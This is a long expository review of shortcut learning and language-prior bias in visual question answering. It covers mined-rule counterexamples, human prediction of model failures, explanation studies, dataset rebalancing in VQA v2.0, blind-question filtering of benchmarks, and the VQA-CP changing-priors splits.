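Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts in the data rather than in a model's answers. They described each of the roughly 413,000 training examples in VQA v2.0 by the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. Then they extracted every rule that matched about eight or more examples and gave the right answer for at least 30% of them.

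This produced about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it matched and 99% of 291 validation examples. But it fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?" when the image shows someone holding a racket in front of a soccer field.

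The 90% does not mean that 90% of a model's shortcuts involve the image, because many rules overlap and there are far more ways to combine words with objects than to combine words alone. However, the rules are not just accidents of the training data, since as many exceeded 90% accuracy on the validation set as on the training set.

To test whether models rely on such shortcuts, Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE) from the 63,298 validation examples for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. For another 147,681 "easy" examples, at least one matching rule gives the correct answer.

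| Method | All validation examples | Counterexamples | Easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Question-only model | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| UpDn | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

The mined rules vote on each answer, with more accurate rules counting for more. They ignore word order and object positions, yet they score almost as high overall as a neural network given only the question. They score zero on the counterexamples because of how the researchers chose those examples.

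UpDn scores almost 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall, and so does ViLBERT, which also learned from a large collection of captioned pictures. Dancette and colleagues take this as a sign that both models exploit shortcuts. But the counterexamples also tend to involve unusual questions and rare answers, which would be difficult even for a model that used no shortcuts. Human scores on the same examples would help separate these explanations. Both models also get more than a third of the counterexamples right, so they do more than apply the mined rules.

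One rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the detector has found a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matched 55 validation examples and was wrong for seven. UpDn and ViLBERT both answered "surfing" for all 55. A question-only model agreed with the rule only 23.6% of the time, so the answer did not come from the wording alone. However, Dancette and colleagues picked out the rules that agreed most closely with the models, and with so many rules, a few would match perfectly by chance.

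They also applied seven methods for reducing bias to UpDn. The best raised its score on the counterexamples by only 0.50 points, and three lowered it. Most of these methods target answers learned from the question alone, but a model that answers "tennis" whenever it detects a racket is using the image.

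## Whether people can learn to predict the quirks

If a model fails in regular ways, a person who has watched it answer a few dozen questions should be able to predict some of its failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk with Vicki, their nickname for the hierarchical co-attention model trained on VQA-1.0. In total, 280 workers made about 28,000 predictions.

In failure prediction, a worker saw an image and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The worker did not see the model's answer, because it would have been easy to check against the image. In knowledge prediction, the worker picked the exact answer they thought the model would give from its 1,000 possible answers.

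The researchers used seven questions that each occur more than 100 times in the validation set. The questions are about the number of people, what they are doing, the kind of animal, the room, the time, the colour of an umbrella, and whether it is raining. Each worker did one task with one question and 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. The failure prediction task used images that the question was originally about. The knowledge prediction task used random images, so the question often did not fit the image. The model answers such questions anyway, so workers could still try to predict its answer.

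### Expectations before any practice

In the longer 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested people who knew only that the model was an AI trained to answer questions about images. These people saw a wider range of questions, drawn from the roughly 1,400 most frequent.

In failure prediction, 88 people predicted whether the model would answer questions correctly. They expected it to succeed 75.46% of the time, but it succeeded only 61.52% of the time. Their predictions were right in 59.88% of cases, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. The average of their accuracy on the model's successes and their accuracy on its failures was 54.24%, compared with 50% for always predicting success. These figures imply that people expected a correct answer to about 79% of the questions the model got right and about 70% of those it got wrong, so they could barely tell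 the two apart. They also often expected correct answers to number questions, although counting is one of the model's weakest skills.

Another 173 people tried to predict the model's exact answer and were right 24.81% of the time. Always guessing "yes", the model's most common answer, would have been right 15.79% of the time.

### Practice with feedback

In the main study, some workers saw after each practice image whether the model had answered correctly or, in knowledge prediction, what it had answered. This feedback stopped before the test. Other workers went through the same 100 images without feedback.

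| Strategy or group | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 58.29% | – |
| Always "no", the model's most common answer overall | – | 13.4% |
| Always the model's most common answer to that question | – | 31.43% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 points in failure prediction and by 29.84 points in knowledge prediction. Workers predicted the model's answers with 51.11% accuracy. Someone who knew how often the model gives each answer to a question, but ignored the pictures, could score at most 31.43%, by always naming the most common answer. The workers must therefore have learned something about which pictures lead to which answers.

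The average also includes one very easy question. "No" is presumably an answer to only one of the seven questions, "Is it raining?", so the 13.4% implies that the model answered "no" for about 94% of those test images. On the other six questions, the most common answer was right only about 21% of the time. Even if workers with feedback predicted every answer about rain correctly, they must have averaged about 43% on the other six, about twice that rate.

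The 2017 version takes the most common answers from "the train set", which could weaken this comparison. If this means VQA-1.0's training questions, which fit their pictures, the model's most common answers on random pictures may have been different, and 31.43% would be too low a baseline. But it would have to be nearly 20 points too low to explain the whole difference.

The model's most common answers also show that knowing its general quirks is not enough to predict how it will answer a specific question. It tends to answer "white" to colour questions and "2" to counting questions, but its most common answer was "black" for the colour of the umbrella and "1" for the number of people.

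For failure prediction, the researchers give no baseline for each question, so the 75.75% is harder to interpret. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time about rain and 30% about the time of day. A worker who learned this from the feedback could always predict success for rain and failure for time of day, scoring 90% on the first and 70% on the second without looking at the images. The result therefore does not establish that workers learned to recognise the images that cause failures.

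Some of the gain in knowledge prediction probably came from learning the model's vocabulary. Workers learned that it answers "What time is it?" with periods such as "daytime" rather than clock times, and one complained about having to choose between similar terms for night and day. But workers also noticed quirks. One thought the model chose the brightest colour in the picture, and another noticed that it answered "noon" or "morning" when there was food. These comments are only impressions, but nobody had told the workers about the dominant-colour quirk.

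Workers seem to have learned quickly. Those given feedback averaged 49.3% during practice, including their first guesses, and 51.1% in the test. Practising on montages of pictures with the same answer worked less well. Workers who did this scored 68.7% during practice but only 41.6% on single images afterwards.

### Explanations made no significant difference

Researchers often hope that showing people how a model works inside will help them understand its behaviour. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation. Confidence bars showed the probabilities of the model's top five answers without naming the answers. Attention maps showed how heavily the model weighted each image region and each word of the question. Grad-CAM produced a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the model's most likely answer.

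None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task. This was true when workers received explanations and feedback together, when they saw explanations only during practice, and when workers without feedback saw them only in the test. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. According to the 2017 version, two workers did each task for each question and type of explanation, so each average is based on about 14 people. The comparison with and without feedback may be based on fewer, because that version describes two workers per question for it but gives a total of 28 workers, which is enough for only one per question.

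### Automatic failure predictors

The researchers also built programs to predict the model's failures. All the scores below are for the test questions and images that the workers saw in failure prediction.

| Information the program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 60% |
| The entropy of its answer probabilities | 60% |
| Its five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
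| The question and the image | 65% |
| The question and the Grad-CAM heat map | 73.14% |
| The probabilities of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

These results suggest why the confidence bars did not help. Even a neural network trained on the five highest probabilities scored only about three points higher than always predicting success would have. The heat maps seem to contain some information about failures, but the workers evidently failed to use it.

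The probabilities of all 1,000 answers probably work much better because they show which answers the model favours. A program could learn from them that "tennis" is usually right and "5" usually wrong, but it couldn't learn this from five unlabelled bars. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that displaying this program's prediction might itself be a useful explanation.

They warn against using these scores to rank programs against people. The neural networks trained on about 81,000 examples, while the workers had 50. The best program also received the model's output, which no worker saw.

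Programs can also predict some errors of newer models. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses only the inputs. Given one question that a model gets wrong and one that it gets right, the classifier assigns a higher risk of error to the first about 80% of the time. This measure differs from accuracy, so comparing it with the 81% accuracy figure does not show whether newer models are more or less predictable than older ones.

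### How far the result extends

The study covered seven questions and one model. The researchers gave each worker a single question to make patterns easier to spot. Someone who uses a VQA model in practice asks many different questions and may ask each only once, so 50 examples would probably teach them much less.

The workers were also a selected group, since only people willing to do long tasks took part. Knowledge prediction took about 24 minutes on average, which is unusually long for Mechanical Turk. The study did not test whether people who predict a model better also work with it better, although that question motivated the research.

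There are a few hints that the skill is more general. In a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback, a VQA researcher scored 80% and a computer vision researcher who did not work on VQA scored 60%, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this comparison anecdotal. The 2017 version also mentions informal studies, without giving figures, in which people's ability to predict one VQA model carried over to another.

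### Studies where explanations helped

*Multimodal Explanations* (2018) reports that explanations helped people in a similar task. People saw an image, a question and its correct answer, and judged whether the model, which was right half the time, had answered correctly. Their judgments were right in 57.5% of cases without an explanation and in 70.0% with a written reason and a map of the supporting image regions.

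The written reasons may have revealed the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer to "Is the water calm?" is "no", but the model's reason is that there are no waves. A reader can infer that the model answered "yes" and was wrong. A heat map over the water would not reveal this. Both studies can therefore be right, because an explanation that discloses the answer can help people detect an error without helping them understand how the model behaves.

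Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, ran a larger test of failure prediction, with 90 people and an attention model trained on VQA v2.0. Everyone saw the model's answer after each prediction, including a control group that received no explanations. The other groups saw attention maps, labelled objects, written descriptions or combinations of these. These groups predicted the model's success more accurately than the control group, but the improvement was significant only for questions the model got wrong.

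This conflicts with Chandrasekaran and colleagues' result, though the studies differ. Some of the explanations in the 2020 study used human descriptions of the picture, which the model did not receive. The researchers also excluded yes/no and counting questions, so their result does not cover quirks such as answering "2". Their statistical test appears to treat more than 10,000 predictions as independent, although each group had only 15 people. This probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

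Explanations could also mislead people in that study. When the model was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful tended to predict less accurately.

People seem to find coarser predictions easier, such as which kinds of question a model handles best. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank how well a model handled questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting. After about 100 examples, the rankings of people without attention maps correlated at 0.757 with one model's actual ranking and 0.611 with another's. With attention maps, the correlations were 0.805 and 0.921.

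People therefore learned much of the ranking just from watching the models answer, which agrees with the 2018 study's finding that feedback helped. The evidence that attention maps help is weaker, because each group had only 10 people and the gain for the first model was not significant. The large gain for the second model was partly due to its control group's low score. Ranking four kinds of question is also much easier than predicting individual errors, since a person can learn that a model is bad at counting without knowing which pictures it will miscount.

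### Explanations that make a model look better than it is

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice that a VQA model lacks colour information. They gave the models greyscale images but showed 160 people the colour originals, without mentioning the difference. For the greyscale condition, they chose only questions that the models answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. Half of the people saw only the models' answers, and the other half also saw written explanations.

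In the greyscale condition, people gave the models low ratings for recognising colours, but those who saw explanations rated them higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 1.93 to 2.36 with explanations and 1.69 to 1.84 without. People who saw explanations also gave higher ratings for shapes, materials and overall competence.

The explanations often mentioned colours that were missing from the input. Asked what season it was in a greyscale picture, one model answered "fall" and explained this partly by saying that the trees were green. Sieker and colleagues think the models guessed such colours from the question or the general context. The same kind of guessing that leads a model to answer "yellow" to a question about a banana can make its explanation look as if it were based on the image. Participants gave ratings rather than predictions, so the study does not measure how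 well people could foresee particular errors.

### Judging answers without seeing the image

In all these studies people could see the image, but many people who need a VQA model, such as blind users, cannot. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a vision-language model's answer was correct from its written explanation, without the image. They then added a quality score based on the share of the explanation's visual details that another model can confirm in the image and on how well the explanation rules out alternative answers.

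Showing people this score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Like the earlier studies, this result suggests that people need more than a plausible explanation to identify errors. The score helps because it adds a new check against the image.

How much the score helps probably depends on the questions. The researchers tested it on answers from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the score averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, the difference was only 0.06, and GPT-4o's wrong answers scored slightly higher than its correct ones.

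## Rebalancing the data and what bias remained

Many of the quirks start with uneven answers in the training data. To remove the language prior, the dataset has to pair each complete question with pictures that give it different answers. The entropy H(A|Q) then stays high, and a model can get its loss below that level only by using the image. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset is not enough, because the opening words of a question would still predict most answers. Balancing them within each question prefix is not enough either. If "yes" were correct for exactly half of the "Is there a" questions, but for nearly all of those about clocks and hardly any of those about giraffes, a model would only have to process one more word to predict the answer.

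### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang and colleagues tried this with the yes/no questions about VQA-1.0's clip-art scenes, which are much easier to edit than photographs. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a scene and a question, and asked them to change the scene so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could move the sun into open sky.

The workers had to change as little as possible. They were told to try changing facial expressions and poses first, then to move objects, and to add or remove objects only if nothing else worked. The question also had to keep making sense, so if it asked whether the woman was sitting on the couch, a worker could not delete the woman.

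After the editing, 20.48% of the test examples still lacked a matching scene with the opposite answer, down from 92.65%. For 5.93% of the test examples, the clip-art library did not contain what the worker needed. For the other 14.55%, most annotators gave the edited scene a different answer from the one the worker had intended.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on the old and the balanced data, using training sets of similar size, and tested each on both versions.

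| Model | Old training, old test | Balanced training, old test | Old training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (old test) or "no" (balanced test) | 68.67% | 68.67% | 63.85% | 63.85% |
| Question-only | 78.90% | 60.80% | 65.98% | 63.33% |
| Question and whole scene | 78.49% | 69.19% | 65.89% | 71.03% |
| Question and the objects it names | 79.20% | 72.80% | 68.08% | 74.65% |

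On the old data, a model given a description of the whole scene scored slightly below the question-only model. On the balanced data, adding the same description raised the score by 7.70 points. The model and its input were the same, so the old data must have done little to train the model to use the scene. The question-only model learned nothing useful from the balanced data and scored slightly below a program that always answers "no".

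Training on balanced data lowered scores on the old test, by 6.40 points for the best model. We should expect this, since biased answers score well on that test. Anyone comparing models on the old test alone would therefore have chosen the more biased one.

A stricter test gives credit only if the model answers correctly for both scenes in a pair. A question-only model always scores zero, because it gives both scenes the same answer. Balanced training raised the whole-scene model from 3.20% to 23.13% and the best model from 9.84% to 34.73%. Tossing a coin for each scene would get both right in 25% of pairs, slightly more than the whole-scene model managed after balanced training.

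Balanced data may also influence which model designs researchers choose. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes a model tuned on these balanced scenes. On the ordinary clip-art data, the model's largest gains were on number questions. The paper suggests, but does not firmly conclude, that competing models relied on "2" and "3" being common answers.

### Finding a second photograph

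In VQA v2.0, Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to all kinds of questions. They could not ask workers to edit a photograph, so they had them find a different one.

Each photograph in VQA-1.0 was matched with the 24 photographs whose vectors, the 4,096 numbers from VGGNet's last hidden layer, were closest to its own. A worker saw these 24 along with the original photograph, the question and its answer, and had to pick one of the 24 for which the question made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if there is a woman in the picture, and workers had to pass a test showing they understood this rule. If none of the 24 worked, they could select "not possible". Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph, and their most common answer became the new label.

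This produced about 479,000 complementary images and brought the dataset to about 1.1 million image-question pairs. VQA v2.0 keeps the original pairs from VQA-1.0 alongside the new ones.

The results below are for the validation sets. The "half" training set contains balanced data but is about as large as the old one.

| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, balanced test | Half balanced training, balanced test | Full balanced training, balanced test |
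|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |
| Hierarchical co-attention | 57.09% | 50.31% | 51.88% | 54.57% |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| Question-only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% | 24.04% |

Every model trained on the old data lost between six and seven points on the balanced test. These losses understate the effect because about 121,000 of the test's 214,000 examples still use the old pictures. The scores imply that on the new pictures alone, the question-only model was right about 33% of the time and CNN+LSTM about 39%, both about 15 points below their scores on the old pictures.

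### Did the models ignore the image?

Goyal and colleagues write that language priors lead to models that ignore visual information, and they take the losses as confirmation that the models had been exploiting those priors. The losses do support the claim that the models exploited priors, but CNN+LSTM was not ignoring the image. If it had been, it would have had no lead over the question-only model on either test. The question-only model lost 6.81 points and CNN+LSTM lost 6.84, so the lead barely changed, from 6.19 points to 6.16.

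CNN+LSTM's lead is more impressive than it looks, because the new pictures were unusually hard for that model. Goyal and colleagues chose the candidates by comparing VGGNet vectors, and CNN+LSTM's only information about an image is the same kind of vector, so it should have trouble distinguishing the two pictures in a pair. MCB uses a different image network, ResNet, and its lead grew slightly, from 12.15 points to 12.82.

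The models made limited use of the image, and this use carried over to the new pictures. The old data had inflated the part of their scores that they could have earned without the image. The lead is only an average, though, so the image could have helped CNN+LSTM on some kinds of question and hurt it on others without changing the total.

Training on balanced data increased the use of the image. CNN+LSTM's lead rose to 7.76 points with half the training set and 8.61 with the full set, so about two thirds of the improvement came from changing the data and the rest from having more of it.

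The effect also depended on the type of answer. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40% when the test became balanced, and the half training set raised it to 74.89%. On number questions, accuracy fell from 34.80% to 31.61% and recovered to 34.69%. On all other questions, the half training set lowered accuracy slightly, from 47.90% to 47.43%. Only the full set raised it, to 51.23%, which suggests that these questions needed more examples rather than better balanced ones.

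The balanced data also made it easier to tell models apart on yes/no questions. MCB led hierarchical co-attention by only 1.21 points on the old data, but by 5.57 points when both were trained on the full balanced set and tested on balanced data. Balancing the answers did not make either model much better at counting, and the two remained practically level on number questions, at 36.66% and 36.53%.

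### The same question with two photographs

Pairs of photographs offer a more direct check on whether the image changes the answer. Goyal and colleagues report this for hierarchical co-attention.

| Result for a pair | Old training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Same answer to both pictures | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| Different answers | 40.1% | 50.6% |

Balanced training mostly taught the model to repeat its answer much less often. When it gave two different answers, it was hardly better at choosing them. Both were correct in about 34% of such pairs with the old training (13.5 out of 40.1) and about 35% with balanced training (17.7 out of 50.6).

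Changing the answer between the two pictures is still progress, because they normally have different correct answers, and a model that gives the same answer for both must then get at least one wrong. But repeating answers less often does not necessarily mean that the model recognizes the object better.

Later models did better, but the gap between single pictures and pairs remained wide. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) added a counting component to an attention model and reports 65.42% accuracy on the full validation set. When the model had to be right about both pictures in a pair, it scored 37.19%. On questions starting with "How many", which the new component was meant to help with, the two scores were 57.03% and 26.63%.

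### The bias that remained

VQA v2.0 is more balanced than VQA-1.0, but far from perfectly balanced. The entropy of the answers, averaged over question types, rose by 56%. "Baseball" replaced "tennis" as the most common sport, and the two together dominate less than before.

Workers selected "not possible" for 22% of the questions, about 135,000. One cause was rare answers, such as a banana that is not yellow. The other was that two photographs can look alike as a whole without both containing the same small object, so a question about that object often made no sense for any of the 24 candidates. This matters for the dominant-colour quirk, because a question about the colour of a small soda can is one of the least likely to have received a partner. The rebalancing in VQA v2.0 is therefore weakest for the questions that depend most on finding the right object.

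For about 9% of questions, a worker found a partner picture, but the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one, either because they disagreed with the worker or because the worker had made a mistake. Together with the 22% for which workers found no partner, roughly three questions in ten lack a partner with a different answer.

Pairing also can't guarantee that all answers are equally common, even with better workers, because it requires only that the second answer differ from the first. For a yes/no question, the second answer must be the opposite of the first, so each is correct half the time. A counting question has many possible answers. If "2" is correct for 39% of the original pictures, their partners must show some other number, but the partners of the remaining 61% may well show two. If half of them did, "2" would still be correct for about 35% of all the pictures.

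If every question were paired, no single answer would generally be correct for more than half of a question's pictures. A question-only model could therefore still score close to 50%, or even higher with partial credit for questions on which annotators disagree. Trained on the combined training and validation data, the question-only model scored 44.26% overall on the official test set. It scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" scores 61.20%.

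Number questions remained particularly predictable. The question-only model scored 31.55% on them, against 35.18% for CNN+LSTM and 38.28% for MCB. A model that receives no image could not score this high if the answers were spread evenly over many numbers.

*Seeing past words* (2020) found that a version of LXMERT fine-tuned on VQA v2.0 also fell back on common answers such as "one" and "two" when it was uncertain. It scored 53.9% on a separate set of counting questions and 41.8% on a harder version of the set. Fine-tuning had made it better at answering "zero", however, so it did learn something about counting from the dataset beyond the most common answers.

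### Other ways to collect questions

Pairing each picture with another corrects visual priming bias after the questions are written. Visual Dialog, a dataset of conversations about COCO photographs, avoids much of this bias while the questions are being collected. The person asking sees only a caption, and someone who can see the photograph answers. Seeing a clock tower therefore can't prompt a question about it, though the caption still influences what people ask.

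Researchers can also have a program write the questions, which gives them control over the answers. CLEVR does this for computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, and GQA does it for photographs. Both datasets were filtered to remove questions with overly common answers. However, the language is less natural, and templates can introduce patterns of their own.

Kafle and Kanan built a more balanced dataset, TDIUC, and used a different score. Exactly half of its questions about whether an object is present have the answer "yes". They could not balance every type of question, though. The four most common answers still cover more than 85% of the questions about the type of scene, and "two" is the most common answer to counting questions, closely followed by "one".

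They therefore average accuracy over question types, so that common types don't dominate the total. A stricter version also averages over the different answers within each type, which leaves the bias in the data but stops rewarding models for exploiting it. If "two" were correct for 40% of counting questions and there were ten possible counts, a program that always answered "two" would normally score 40%. With the stricter average it would score 10%, because it would be right about one count and wrong about the other nine.

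### Removing questions that models can answer blind

Collecting new pictures is expensive, and many recent benchmarks instead delete questions that a model can answer without the image. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models on questions from 33 datasets without showing them any images. For most datasets with free-form answers, it removed a question if even one model answered correctly. It used more lenient limits for other datasets, and in total removed 53.95% of about 471,000 questions.

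The largest loss, 72.07%, was in a group of general questions drawn almost entirely from VQA v2.0. Joshi and colleagues conclude that language priors alone can answer more than 70% of VQA v2.0's questions. This is hard to reconcile with the dataset's paired construction, since a single question-only model answers well under 70% of its questions correctly.

The number of models probably explains this. Without images, the two halves of a pair are the same question. If one model guesses "yes" and another guesses "no", each half gets a correct answer and both are removed, although neither model used the pictures. The 72.07% is the share of questions that at least one of 27 models answered correctly. Joshi and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses in multiple-choice and counting datasets, but not in VQA v2.0, where many answers are "yes" or "no".

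Removing these questions lowered scores on the general group from 78.9% to 59.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 63.5% to 41.7% for the weaker InternVL2-2B. Scores would fall somewhat even if both models always used the image, because the deleted questions tend to have common answers and are easier. The filter also skews the data the other way. It removes questions about white toilets and keeps those about pink ones, so the obvious answer is less likely to be correct than in the real world.

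Across the 27 models in the same study, adding the image raised accuracy on counting questions by 60.2 points, more than for any other skill that Joshi and colleagues single out. In 2015, the image had barely helped CNN+LSTM with VQA-1.0's number questions. The datasets differ, but models that answer "2" regardless of the picture could not gain that much from seeing it.

Lucky guesses affect other filters too. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a paper on questions about traffic videos, describes a rule called B-Clean that discards a question if either of two models answers it correctly without seeing the video. If both models guessed independently among four answer options, the rule would have a 44% chance of discarding a question that does require the video.

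*Failing to See or Failing to Know* (2026) reduces this problem by first removing yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice with "or". It then replaces each image with a white canvas and drops any question that one of its models still gets right. *MemLens* (2026) filters questions while the benchmark is being built. A language model tries to answer each candidate question from the text alone, and the question is rejected if the model can answer it confidently. This filter does not count a lucky guess as a success, but it depends on the model judging its own certainty well.

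In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) measured how much chance can matter on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions whose makers had already removed those that language models could answer without the image. They gave the questions to three models with and without images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same in both conditions.

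This is weaker evidence against the original filter than it seems, because the two scores would sometimes be equal by chance even if blind answers had nothing to do with the questions. To estimate how often, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, and the scores still matched for 17.0% of questions on average. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points need another explanation. For 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image. All three could answer only 26 of the questions blind.

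The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where a model can plausibly answer from knowledge instead of the picture. Coarse perception, such as recognising the general scene, showed no excess. The filter seems to have worked fairly well, at least for these three models, though one of them often gave no usable answer when the image was missing.

### Training a blind model on the test set

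Testing a model without the image shows only what it can already guess, not what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark. Results from the question-only model for VQA-1.0 did show this, because it had trained on questions from the same dataset. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so nobody can build an equivalent model in the usual way.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose dividing the test set into five parts, training a language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test once. The model never sees an image and never trains on the question it is answering, so any improvement over the untrained model must come from patterns that the questions share.

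| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded scores. The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both generate their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, and more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2", which was also the best-known label bias in VQA-1.0, published ten years earlier. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is correct in none of its 42. Generating questions from templates does not guarantee balanced answers.

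The results for MMMU, a collection of exam-style questions, show why both kinds of test are useful. The blind model learned almost nothing from MMMU's other questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. GPT-4o's success must come mostly from what it learned in pretraining.

Brown and colleagues then repaired VSI-Bench by removing the most predictable questions. They wrote a filter for each type of question. One filter, for example, deleted questions about an object's size when the object was close to the average size for its kind. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

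The effect of pruning was measured on a video model that had trained on 10,000 similar questions. On the original benchmark, this training had raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the video. Pruning lowered the trained model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, which widened the gap from 12.4 points to 16.7.

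A comparison with random deletion is better evidence than a fall in the blind score alone, which would prove little because the filters were designed to remove questions that are easy to guess. When Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of the questions at random, the difference stayed at 12.4 points on average. An automatic version of the procedure widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, a smaller difference than the handwritten filters produced but a larger one than random deletion did.

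The repair removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so the shortened benchmark tests a different mix of skills. The difference widened substantially for only two of the seven models, the ones with the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. Deleting questions can also create new patterns among those that remain, and Brown and colleagues did not rerun their test on the shortened benchmark.

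Cleaning the dataset may also miss some questions that models can answer without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that mentioning a benchmark's name makes models significantly more accurate without images, probably because their training data included the benchmark's patterns or even some of its test questions. A filter that does not mention the name could therefore keep questions that a model can answer from memory. *Mirage Probes* (2026) distinguishes answers based on patterns in the text from answers where a model behaves as if it had received an image when it had not. Better balanced questions should reduce the first kind, but the second probably requires changes to the model itself.

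## Shifted tests and training that discounts the prior

A test cannot expose a model that answers from the language prior if the test and training questions have the same common answers. VQA v2.0 made the distribution of answers more even, but its training and test questions still share the same skews. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-sorted existing questions so that, within each question type, the common answers in training differ from those in the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". VQA-CP v1 uses questions from VQA-1.0, and VQA-CP v2 uses questions from VQA v2.0.

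### Re-sorting the questions

Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions and grouped those with the same question type and the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black and the plate is white.

A program assigns each group as a whole to either the training set or the test set. It goes through the groups one at a time and adds each to the test set, unless it is already in the training set. The program also keeps a list of words that occur in the question types and answers of the test groups but not yet in the training set. At each step, it finds the unassigned group that covers the most words on this list and adds it to the training set. When the test set holds about a third of the data, the program adds all remaining groups to the training set.

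Training and test share most of their vocabulary, which keeps the test fair, since no model could answer "black" without having seen that answer in training. In VQA-CP v1, 98.04% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.07% of the test answers. The photographs are similar too. VQA-CP v2 has about 121,000 images in training and 98,000 in the test, which is more than the 204,721 photographs in all of VQA-1.0, so many photographs must appear in both parts with different questions.

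In VQA-CP v1, "white" and "red" are common training answers to "What color" questions, while "black" is the most common test answer. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions that start with "What color is the". The answer is "white" for 40 of them, "red" for 30 and some other colour for the remaining 30, but never "black". A question-only model will answer "white" every time, so it will be wrong when the test shows a black dog. A model that recognises colours could still be right, because it can learn "black" from questions with other openings, such as "What color are the".

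This is a harsh demand, however. If "black" is never the answer to questions with a given opening in training, then P(black|Q) is zero for that opening, and by Bayes' rule no evidence from the image can raise it. A model that learned the training data perfectly would never answer "black" to such a question, even when that was correct. In practice the limit is less strict, because annotators disagree and networks carry over what they learn from other questions. But VQA-CP still tests a kind of generalisation that the training loss does not reward. Agrawal and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect this of a model that answers for the right reasons.

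### How far the scores fell

They trained each model twice, once on the ordinary training set and once on the re-sorted one, and tested each version on the matching test questions.

| Model | VQA-1.0 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2.0 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer per question type | 35.13% | 8.39% | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question-only | 48.23% | 20.16% | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| CNN+LSTM | 54.40% | 23.51% | 51.61% | 19.73% |
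| Neural module network | 54.83% | 29.64% | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| Stacked attention network | 55.86% | 26.88% | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 60.97% | 34.39% | 59.71% | 36.33% |

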